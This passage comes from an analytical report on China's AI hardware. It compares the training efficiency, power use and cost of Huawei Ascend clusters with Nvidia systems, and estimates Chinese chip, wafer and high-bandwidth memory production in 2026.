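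Meta trains several copies of the model on different text, each on thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only the copy it belongs to restarts, while the others keep training. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. Experiments on 256 chips suggested that the method had no significant effect on the quality of the finished model. It doesn't require strong chips, so Chinese developers could use it, though they would have to adapt it to Huawei's communication software.

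MFU figures often exclude the time lost to failures. In Reflection's run, MFU was 21% when training ran steadily. After each restart, MFU took a median of 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal level, which reduced the average to 18%. The training steps that the developers kept took up 77% of the total time, so over the whole 22 days the cluster delivered about 14% of its peak computing power.

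A company that uses four times as many chips for the same work will have four times as many failures if the chips are equally reliable. There is little public evidence on how reliable Chinese chips are. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports more than two weeks of uninterrupted training on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (Chen Junda, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its Atlas 960E supernode, which has 4,096 chips, is available 99.8% of the time. A 100,000-chip cluster needs about 24 of these supernodes, and if they fail independently, all of them would be available at once about 95% of the time. But availability measures total downtime rather than the number of failures, so short failures could still interrupt training often.

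### Measured training runs

The two Pangu papers contain the best-documented large runs on Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Its MFU on 8,192 chips was about 43% after the team arranged the pipeline, and further software work raised it to more than 52%. The cluster consisted of ordinary eight-chip servers connected by 200-gigabit links, so this result did not require a supernode.

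Training Pangu Ultra MoE initially used 18.9% of the chips' peak computing power on about 4,000 chips, and later 30.0% on about 6,000. Mixture-of-experts models typically use a smaller share than dense models. *AsyncHZP* (2025) reports that, with the same training software, a dense model with 36 billion parameters reached 46% and a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion reached 27%.

The 30% may also be higher than other papers' methods would give. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, and the model uses 39 billion parameters on each token. At six operations per parameter, that is about 57 trillion operations a second for each chip. The usual peak figures for the Ascend 910B, the chip that Huawei's planning software modelled, are 300 trillion or more, which would put the MFU below 20%. Huawei probably got a higher figure because it also counted attention, the calculation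 in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Reflection used the simpler formula, without attention, for its 21%, so the Ascend run was not necessarily more efficient.

In a smaller test, Sun and colleagues trained a dense model with about 7 billion parameters on 64 Ascend 910C chips. Widely used training software reached an MFU of 35.7%, while their own software reached 48.0% on the same hardware, a gain equivalent to adding about a third more chips.

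*Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, from the newsletter China Research Collective, reports an MFU above 30% for further training of the DeepSeek V4 Pro model in June 2026. This would be much higher than the 19.1% that Sun and colleagues measured for a mixture-of-experts model on the same kind of machine. But the newsletter also says that the run used 32-bit numbers, so it is unclear which peak speed the percentage is measured against.

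Results on Nvidia chips vary just as widely. Meta reported 38 to 43% utilization in 2024 for its dense Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models, reports only 19 to 21% for small models on H100s.

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters, dense | 8,192 Ascend | 52% |
| Dense model, about 7 billion | 64 Ascend 910C | 48% |
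| Llama 3, 405 billion, dense | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| Beam, mixture-of-experts | 6,144 Nvidia B300 | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 505 billion | 384 Ascend 910C | 19% |

The table does not prove that Huawei's systems are as good as Nvidia's. The models and counting methods differ, and developers are more likely to publish their best results. A high MFU is also easier to reach on a weaker chip. If a chip takes three times as long to do its arithmetic, a data exchange of the same length takes up a smaller share of the step. A slow chip can therefore have a high MFU and still do less useful work than a faster one.

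Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's more mature software gives its chips higher utilisation in practice. *SpikingBrain* offers a fairer test than most because it reports training the same 7-billion-parameter model in the same arrangement on Nvidia's A800 and MetaX's C550. MFU was 25.8% on the A800 and 23.4% on the C550, even though the MetaX cluster had to use older software. The Nvidia chips thus used their peak speed about 10% more efficiently. This was a small model, and the gap could be wider for a large one.

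### How many weaker chips replace a strong one

Two clusters do the same useful work when the number of chips, multiplied by the peak speed of each and by the MFU, is the same for both. With both peaks in the same number format, the number of weaker chips needed is therefore:

weaker chips = stronger chips × (strong peak ÷ weak peak) × (strong MFU ÷ weak MFU)

The B300 peaks at 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Its FP8 peak should be about twice that, or 4,500 trillion, compared with 1,000 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. In FP4, Epoch AI lists 13,500 trillion for the B300 and 2,000 trillion for the Ascend 950.

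| Replacing 1,000 Nvidia chips | Peak ratio | Huawei chips needed at equal MFU | If MFU is 40% on Nvidia and 30% on Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 with Ascend 950, FP8 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| B300 with Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 3.2 | 3,200 | 4,300 |
| B300 with Ascend 950, FP8 | 4.5 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| B300 with Ascend 950, FP4 | 6.75 | 6,750 | 9,000 |

The FP4 row matters mainly for inference. The 910C row uses the peak of roughly 706 trillion operations a second that Sun and colleagues used to calculate their MFU. With Huawei's advertised peak of about 780 trillion, the ratio would be 2.9.

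Measured work per chip avoids this uncertainty, because the peak cancels out. In Reflection's run, each B300 did about 470 trillion useful operations a second. Each 910C did about 135 trillion in the 505-billion-parameter run, so matching one B300 would take about 3.5 of them. It would take about 8 of the older chips that trained Pangu Ultra MoE. These ratios are rough because the runs trained different models on clusters of different sizes.

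By the same reasoning, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 does as much useful work as Nvidia's 72-chip cabinet even if its MFU is only 60% as high. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a Huawei presentation, gives their peaks as 300 and 180 PFLOPS respectively.

For very large clusters the formula becomes circular, because extra chips cause more failures, which require still more chips. Suppose a Chinese company wants to match 10,000 B300s with Ascend 950s in FP8. It would need 45,000 at equal efficiency. If there is one failure for every 30,000 chip-hours and each one stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, it would need about 69,000. At that rate of loss, adding chips beyond 90,000 would reduce useful output. If better recovery software cuts each stoppage to 3 minutes, as with Meta's method, about 48,000 chips are enough.

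### Huawei's simulation of a 100,000-card cluster

Wang Tao said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time and that supernodes bring a 2.75-fold gain in model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Both figures come from Huawei's simulations. According to Chen Junda, the gain is for 4,000-card supernodes compared with eight-card servers, and MFU in a 100,000-card cluster is often below 30%.

These numbers cannot all apply to the same case. If the ordinary cluster had an MFU of 30%, the supernodes would reach about 82%, far above any measured result in this section. The claim is plausible only if the ordinary cluster's MFU was well below 30%. It would be 19% if the supernodes matched Pangu Ultra's 52%, and 11% if they matched Pangu Ultra MoE's 30%.

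The 40% figure is also too low to explain the gain. If chips spend 40% of their time waiting for data, removing the wait makes training only 1.67 times as fast. For faster communication alone to make training 2.75 times as fast, the chips would have to spend at least 64% of their time waiting, which "more than 40%" does not rule out. Supernodes could also reduce other losses, for example by letting developers divide each layer among more chips and use fewer pipeline stages.

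An MFU of 11 to 19% on ordinary servers is conceivable for a mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters on 100,000 cards. But this is a seller's estimate of the benefit of its own product, and simulations tend to leave out real delays. The planning software for Pangu Ultra MoE, a separate Huawei model, predicted 15.5 seconds for a training pass that took 17.2.

The network may also perform less well as supernodes grow. All the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 can exchange data at full speed, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei can't extend this to the 8,192 chips of the full-size Atlas 950. There, data for distant chips have to cross shared links that may be congested. Outsiders can't estimate the loss because Huawei has not published the bandwidth between distant parts of the machine.

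## What the extra chips cost in electricity and money

Each of Huawei's latest AI chips costs more than a hundred times as much as the electricity to run it for a year. The chips use several times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, but in western China this adds only a few per cent to the cost of a cluster. How their price compares with Nvidia's depends on the job, because Huawei's chips are expensive for the arithmetic they can do but fairly cheap for their memory speed.

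### Power per operation

The best-known comparison, now out of date, is from April 2025, when Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with the GB200 NVL72, then Nvidia's leading cabinet. According to their figures, reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the Huawei machine drew 559 kilowatts for a peak of 300 16-bit PFLOPS, or 1.9 kilowatts per PFLOPS. Nvidia's drew 145 kilowatts for 180 PFLOPS, or 0.8 kilowatts per PFLOPS. Huawei's machine needed about 2.3 times as much power per PFLOPS, but this ratio is only approximate, since the text of the original analysis gives 2.5 and its subtitle 2.6.

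With its share of the switches and other equipment, a Huawei Ascend 910C drew about 1.5 kilowatts, less than the 2.0 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but it did only about a third as much arithmetic. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. For the same memory bandwidth it used 1.8 times as much, so the gap could be narrower in inference.

Huawei and Nvidia have since released new machines. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists about 100 kilowatts of power for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Nvidia gives a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts for its current cabinet, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

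| Machine | Kilowatts per PFLOPS, 16-bit | Kilowatts per PFLOPS, FP8 | Watts per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 (2025) | 1.9 | Not supported | 455 |
| GB200 NVL72 (2025) | 0.8 | About 0.4 | 252 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (2026) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 391 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 0.8 | 0.18 | 162 |

The efficiency gap has widened to about 4 times in 16-bit arithmetic and more than 9 times in FP8, though it is only 2.4 times in memory bandwidth. Nvidia hardly improved its efficiency in 16-bit work and focused on shorter formats. Its new cabinet is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit. The Ascend 950 uses more power than the 910C for the same 16-bit work. Even when the 950 runs a job in FP8 that the 910C has to run in 16-bit, it is only about 10% more efficient.

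These figures probably understate Huawei's disadvantage. Nvidia's 227 kilowatts is a ceiling that engineers use to plan wiring and cooling, and real jobs often stay below it. Huawei's figure leaves out the separate switch cabinets in its larger supernodes. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of its new chips, with a combined peak of 700 EFLOPS in FP8. The same power would run 1,000 Huawei cabinets with a peak of 59 EFLOPS, leaving none for cooling. If Huawei's clusters also ran at 30% utilisation and Nvidia's at 40%, the earlier 9-fold gap would become 12-fold.

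Huawei announced how much power the new optical links in its next supernode, the Atlas 960E, will save, but not how much the whole machine will use. At the peak speed that TechNode gives, the links save about 0.07 kilowatts per PFLOPS in FP8. That is more than a third of what Nvidia's whole cabinet uses for the same arithmetic, which suggests that Huawei's older optical links used a lot of electricity.

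### The annual bill

The table below converts these ratios into yearly electricity bills, assuming the machines run at full power all year. It also assumes operators pay 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia and 9 cents in the United States, roughly the industrial rate there. Each Nvidia system in the table has the same peak computing power as the Huawei machine above it. Cooling the building would add to every bill.

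| System | Electricity a year | Bill in Inner Mongolia | Bill in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 4.9 GWh | $245,000 | $441,000 |
| Equivalent in GB200 cabinets (16-bit) | 2.1 GWh | $106,000 | $191,000 |
| Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips | 14.0 GWh | $701,000 | $1,261,000 |
| Equivalent in Vera Rubin cabinets (FP8) | 1.5 GWh | $74,000 | $134,000 |

In 2025, cheap Chinese electricity almost made up for the inefficiency of Huawei's systems. A CloudMatrix384 in Inner Mongolia cost about 28% more to power than an equivalent Nvidia system in the United States. With the 2026 machines, the Chinese operator pays five times as much for electricity as the American one.

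### Whether cheap power makes up for it

Patel and colleagues argued that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They said China added as much generating capacity after 2011 as the entire American grid has. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) also calls cheap and abundant power one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

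Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that existing and planned data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had a combined capacity of about 12.5 gigawatts, against 1.2 gigawatts in operation in 2025. The city attracts technology companies because its electricity is cheap, it is close to Beijing and the local government supports them. An Ascend 950 uses 1.6 kilowatts, so 12.5 gigawatts could run about 8 million of them, not counting the power needed for cooling. China's two largest state telecom carriers ordered about 115,000 cards in the autumn of 2026. Much of Ulanqab's capacity is only planned, but the 1.2 gigawatts operating in 2025 could run more than six times that many.

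Companies have nevertheless complained about the cost. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify. Il Sole 24 Ore and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) both summarise that report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* notes that the *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources, so all these accounts depend on the same unnamed sources.

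Halving the price of electricity offsets a doubling in its use. According to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*, industry experts say that Chinese chips use 30 to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20. If that figure is for the same amount of work, an operator who gets the full discount pays 25 to 35% less for electricity than one with H20s. The H20 was the comparison that mattered to Chinese companies in 2025. The discount is far too small to close the gap with the Vera Rubin. An Atlas 950 on half-price power would still cost nearly five times as much to run as the equivalent Nvidia system at the full Inner Mongolian price.

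But electricity costs little compared with the machine itself. A 1,024-chip Atlas 950 costs about 580 million yuan ($83 million) at the prices that state carriers paid in late 2026, and a year's electricity costs less than 1% of that. Over five years, the extra power it uses compared with Nvidia's equivalent adds about 4% to the purchase price. Even if electricity in eastern China cost twice as much, it would add only about 8%. China can therefore tolerate the inefficiency largely because the chips are so expensive, though cheap power also helps. Companies may have complained because they had already bought their chips, and electricity was one of the few costs they could still reduce.

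The subsidies move the cost from technology companies to local governments. Generating the extra electricity also causes pollution that no one is charged for. Patel and colleagues write that coal has supplied most of the growth in China's power generation.

### What the carriers pay for supernodes

The large state telecom carriers buy by public tender, so their orders are the best evidence of what supernodes cost. In September 2026 China Mobile invited bids for 20,480 cards, 448 network switches and 82 storage systems. Zhidongxi's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reports that five suppliers shared the order, worth 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng divided that total by the number of cards and got about 570,000 yuan ($81,000) each, according to Eastmoney's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026).

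That price seems to exclude value-added tax. A subsidiary of the camera maker Dahua won a fifth of the cards, and a fifth of the total is 2.33 billion yuan. Dahua put its contract at 2.63 billion yuan, which is about 2.33 billion plus 13% tax.

China Telecom's order for an estimated 5,248 servers is larger, with a price limit of 25.788 billion yuan including tax, according to Caixin. CNFOL's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026) adds that the order also covers 110 storage systems, 374 switches, and setting up and testing the clusters. The limit works out at 4.9 million yuan per server. If each server holds eight cards, as in an earlier China Mobile order, that is about 42,000 cards at 614,000 yuan each, or 543,000 before tax. C114's *253亿超级大单！中国电信智算超节点集采落地* (2026) reported on 9 December that the contracts came to about 25.3 billion yuan, which lowers the price to about 533,000 yuan per card before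 tax.

The two carriers' prices are within 7% of each other, which makes the assumption of eight cards per server more credible. China Telecom planned to spend about 73 billion yuan on all its equipment and networks in 2026, with 35% for computing, so this order equals about a year's computing budget. The contract runs until the end of 2027.

Storage accounts for little of the price. In October China Mobile capped the price of 640 storage systems at 2.335 billion yuan, or 3.6 million yuan each, according to C114's *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套* (2026). At that price, the 82 systems in the supernode order would cost about 300 million yuan, less than 3% of the total. Even if each of the 448 switches cost a million yuan, more than 530,000 yuan per card would remain for the chips, the servers and the links inside the supernodes.

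Prices seem to have risen quickly. Kuai Keji's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) reports that by August China Mobile had spent 3.35 billion yuan on more than 10,000 Ascend cards in two earlier purchases, or at most 335,000 yuan per card. The autumn price was at least 70% higher. The new orders may be for a better chip or include more equipment, but suppliers can probably also charge more because chips are scarce. On 20 November China Mobile began a second round for 52,160 cards, which Guolian Minsheng expects to cost about 30 billion yuan.

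### Buildings, repairs and software

Weaker chips also take up more space. ifeng's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reports that the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 shown in Shanghai filled 16 computing cabinets. By Huawei's specifications, together the cabinets reach 941 PFLOPS in FP8, three-quarters of the figure for a single Nvidia Vera Rubin cabinet. A full Atlas 950, with 160 cabinets, would match six of Nvidia's, close to the five in Peddie's comparison.

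Each Huawei computing cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes and needs liquid cooling, which many older data centres do not have. Huawei therefore also sells an air-cooled supernode, the Atlas 850E, which fits into ordinary cabinets and saves customers the cost of a refit. It is much smaller, though, with at most 96 cards. Guo writes that linking more chips has multiplied the number of servers and the floor space, and with them the electricity use and the rent.

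Replacing failed optical modules probably costs less than electricity. Patel and colleagues give two counts of the modules in a CloudMatrix384, about 5,400 and 6,912. If each module fails once in a million hours, the operator has to replace between 47 and 61 a year. At an assumed 5,000 yuan each, the replacements cost at most about 300,000 yuan a year, less than a fifth of the machine's electricity bill in Inner Mongolia.

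The cost of moving software from Nvidia's CUDA system depends more on the number of programs than on the number of chips. If a company needs 40 engineers for six months to adapt its models to Ascend chips, and each engineer costs 1 million yuan a year, it spends 20 million yuan whether it has 100 cards or 10,000. With 10,000 cards, that adds only 2,000 yuan to the 570,000 yuan price of each card, but with 100 cards it adds 200,000 yuan, or about a third. Some of the work has to be repeated for every new model.

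This is one reason carriers and the largest technology companies can adopt Chinese chips more easily than start-ups can. Huawei has tried to reduce the cost by publishing the source code of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. By July 2026, CANN had more than 3,500 active developers a month. If a few of those developers adapt a popular open model to run on Huawei's chips, thousands of customers can use the result without repeating the work.

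### Cost per chip, per operation and per token

An Ascend card is cheaper than the Nvidia chips on sale in China, but not by every measure. The table uses traders' asking prices for Nvidia servers in November 2026 and assumes that a Blackwell server contains eight B300 chips. For Huawei, it assumes that the carriers are buying the Ascend 950DT, which is likely but not certain. The larger of the two types that China Telecom ordered supports up to 1,024 cards, as does the Atlas 950.

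| Chip | Price per chip | Price per PFLOPS in FP8 | Price per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 570,000 yuan | 620,000 yuan | 143,000 yuan |
| H200 | 750,000 yuan | 380,000 yuan | 156,000 yuan |
| B300 | 2,500,000 yuan | 560,000 yuan | 313,000 yuan |

The Ascend is the most expensive of the three for arithmetic, even though traders charge a large premium for Nvidia chips, but the cheapest for memory bandwidth. A company that trains models or processes long documents would therefore save money with H200s if it could get them, while one that mainly generates text might do slightly better with Ascends. The carriers' price includes switches and storage, which the traders' prices do not, so the table somewhat overstates the relative cost of Ascend chips.

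Buyers who do not need a supernode get less computing power from the same chip. According to Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*, eight 950DTs in an ordinary server reach 6.43 PFLOPS in FP8, about an eighth less than eight in a supernode cabinet. Both machines have 96 gigabytes of memory per chip, rather than the 144 that Huawei announced in 2025. This reduces the high-bandwidth memory of a 1,024-chip supernode from about 147 terabytes to 98, so a very large model needs more chips.

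The H200's price advantage per PFLOPS used to be much larger. An H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan a year earlier, or about 130,000 yuan per PFLOPS, a fifth of the present Ascend price. American export rules and Chinese import limits have since made Nvidia chips scarce in China, which is much of the reason Huawei can compete on price.

For a company that sells answers, the most useful measure is the cost per token:

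cost per million tokens = cost of a chip per hour ÷ millions of tokens it writes per hour

If an Ascend card lasts five years, its price works out to 13 yuan an hour. Electricity in Inner Mongolia adds about 0.55 yuan, or 4%. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip, or 7 million an hour, when running DeepSeek-R1 on the older 910C. At that speed, a million tokens would cost about 1.9 yuan, or nearly 4 yuan if the chip were in use only half the time. At the price China Mobile paid in August, the cost would be about 1.2 yuan, close to the 1 yuan that an employee of the server maker IEIT Systems gave to Liu. These estimates exclude buildings, staff and the processing of users' prompts.

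Idle time and the card's resale value therefore affect the cost of a token far more than electricity does. Guo writes that some high-end cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. If an Ascend card did the same, each hour would cost its owner about 4 yuan instead of 13. The owner of a lesser-known chip with no second-hand buyers would get no such reduction.

Nvidia projects that the Vera Rubin will cut the cost per token to a tenth of the GB200's. The projection covers one model and one kind of use, but part of the saving is easy to explain, since the new cabinet has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and is much faster with short number formats. A Chinese company that sells AI services abroad has to compete with rivals who can buy these machines, while at home most of its competitors face the same shortage.

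### Renting instead of buying

Start-ups usually rent chips. A start-up that bought 1,000 Ascend cards would have to pay 570 million yuan before it had trained anything. Zhipu and MiniMax spend more on cloud services than they earn, but training leading models is expensive whether a company rents or owns its chips, so their spending doesn't show that renting costs more.

Whether a company should rent or buy chips depends mainly on how steadily it uses them. If a cloud provider charges 20 yuan an hour for a card that costs 13.6 yuan an hour to buy and run, owning is cheaper over five years only when the card is busy more than about two-thirds of the time. Renting would therefore be cheaper for a start-up that trains for three months and then spends three months on other work, while buying would be cheaper for a company such as Alibaba, whose chief executive says that almost none of its cards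 are idle.

Renting older or less popular capacity can be cheap. In a 2026 tender, the government information centre of Guangxi, a region in southern China, offered at most 41.94 million yuan for the use of 354 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, including storage and management software, or about 118,000 yuan per PFLOPS. Buying the same peak capacity in Ascend 950s would cost ten times as much, so a supplier could not recover the cost of new chips from a contract of a year or two and would have to use older or cheaper ones. The same tender allowed up to 15.2 million yuan for a second lot of 35 PFLOPS, which is nearly four times as much per PFLOPS, but that lot included more storage. Prices for rented computing power therefore mean little unless the customer knows what else the contract includes.

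Chinese companies have often preferred to rent Nvidia chips abroad to train leading models. Huxiu reports that about a third of the $49 billion invested in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor is Chinese-backed, and that ByteDance alone has put in more than $2.1 billion. Guo writes that the same advanced chips cost several times as much in China as abroad, so Chinese companies with foreign customers often use foreign computing power too.

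At the price of an H200 server in China before the recent rise, a foreign data centre would spend about a fifth as much on chips per PFLOPS as a buyer of Ascend 950s. The data centre's owner would keep part of that saving as profit, but renting abroad would probably still be cheaper for training, where the American licence rule of November 2026 allows it. Buying weaker Nvidia cards also avoids the price of supernodes. Chinese internet companies have ordered RTX Pro 5500s, which have a list price of about $12,000 (80,000 yuan) each, a seventh of what the carriers pay for an Ascend card.

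## Whether China can make enough chips and memory

Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips for Chinese customers in 2026, mainly because they are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, only about a sixth of them with HBM from Chinese factories. The rest use slower memory, or foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

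Clustering adds to the shortage. Matching the peak FP8 performance of 1,000 Nvidia B300s takes 4,500 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and each one needs a processor, a package and its own memory. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so a Chinese cluster with the same peak uses about 2.7 times as much HBM.

### SMIC's process and capacity

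A factory prints many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors on ASML's older machines, printing in several passes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one older ASML model, which could still go to some SMIC sites, can make 7-nanometre-class chips if the maker accepts slow production and many rejects.

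SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, so SMIC needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes vary widely. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC of 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei Asia reported in early 2026 that the whole country made fewer than 20,000, presumably also per month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One of its sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Huxiu puts SMIC's older N+2 process alone at 70,000 a month in 2026. These sources may define "advanced" differently, and some may count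 installed machines while others count finished wafers.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined SMIC in the effort with technical help from Huawei, and several Huawei-linked companies are preparing factories in southern China. But an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers would struggle to expand very quickly with so many restrictions on equipment.

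### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. With defects spread evenly over the wafer, the share of working dies is roughly:

share that work = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same density of defects. The table applies that density to Huawei's two main AI chips, each of which needs two working dies.

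| Chip | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | About 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 |

The 950 has a third less total processing performance than the 910C, but a wafer produces about 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs, and so about 2.4 times as much computing power. The table supports McGuire's suspicion that the weaker chip is a sign of trouble at SMIC, but it also shows that making the die smaller was a sensible response. Actual yields are secret and could be higher, since designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part.

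Judging by these numbers, wafers are probably not the tightest limit. Huxiu expects 2.6 million AI chips from 840,000 wafers a year (70,000 a month), or about three per wafer. A wafer should yield more than that, even with the 910C's large dies. Most of the wafers must therefore go to other products, unless yields are far worse than in the example. Patel and colleagues write that only a fairly small share of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascend dies in 2025, because small phone processors were better business. Central and local governments help decide who gets the capacity, and Nikkei Asia's sources say that Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip company and Sugon.

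Nikkei Asia nevertheless calls advanced processor capacity a key bottleneck, which is reasonable given its own figures. At seven chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would make 1.7 million 910Cs a year, leaving no wafers for phone chips. The 950 has smaller dies, so the same wafers would make 6 million 950s.

New capacity also takes months to reach customers. JP Morgan estimates, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, a production line that starts up in December 2026 would deliver its first Ascends in about August 2027.

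### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to how many chips SMIC can make, because TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies before the supply was cut off. Patel and colleagues say the trade violated US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Together these chips needed about 2 million dies. TSMC's dies could have met that entire need, with roughly 900,000 left to cover packaging losses.

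SMIC was also making Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of these chips would have to wait for memory. McGuire thinks it possible that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs on the market. A teardown of one 910C found dies from TSMC, but a single chip is weak evidence about the rest. The stock of TSMC dies was due to run out by about June 2026, so the Ascend 950 is a better test of what SMIC can produce than any earlier chip.

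### Packaging

The dies and the HBM then go side by side onto an interposer, a base that links them through thousands of fine connections. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists this kind of packaging, advanced processors and HBM as severely constrained in China. Epoch AI is more optimistic about packaging because foreign chip companies have sent such work to Chinese firms for decades, and US export controls do not explicitly cover many of the tools.

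Each 910C that fails in packaging wastes two working dies and eight stacks of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. Raising that rate to 90% would produce an eighth more chips from the same memory.

Packaging will become harder as each chip needs more silicon. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in 2028, four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Unless the design becomes much more efficient, each 970 will need more than three times as much silicon as a 950. By then China could be short of wafers again, even if it has plenty of memory.

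### How the HBM stockpile built up and ran down

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced its controls on HBM and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

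Epoch AI estimated how much of the memory stockpile was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 16-gigabyte stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. The chips that Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including packaging losses. The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. The use of smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

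| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the total is the 950PR, which explains why Huawei is doing better than Patel and colleagues predicted. They wrote in 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway in the 950PR, which is designed for processing prompts, where memory speed matters less. This got around the shortage, but it leaves customers with fewer chips that are good at training and at generating answers.

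The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors and calls it highly speculative. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes one route, in which companies in third countries build HBM into partly finished modules that they can still ship to China, where someone removes the memory and repackages it with a Chinese processor.

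### CXMT and domestic HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies joined by vertical wires, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that about 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 worked and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If each layer carries the same risk, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

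Later reporting suggests yields have not improved much. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E, a newer type, at 20 to 30%. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, reaches about 70%. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of December, because Chinese chipmakers could not find enough memory elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027.

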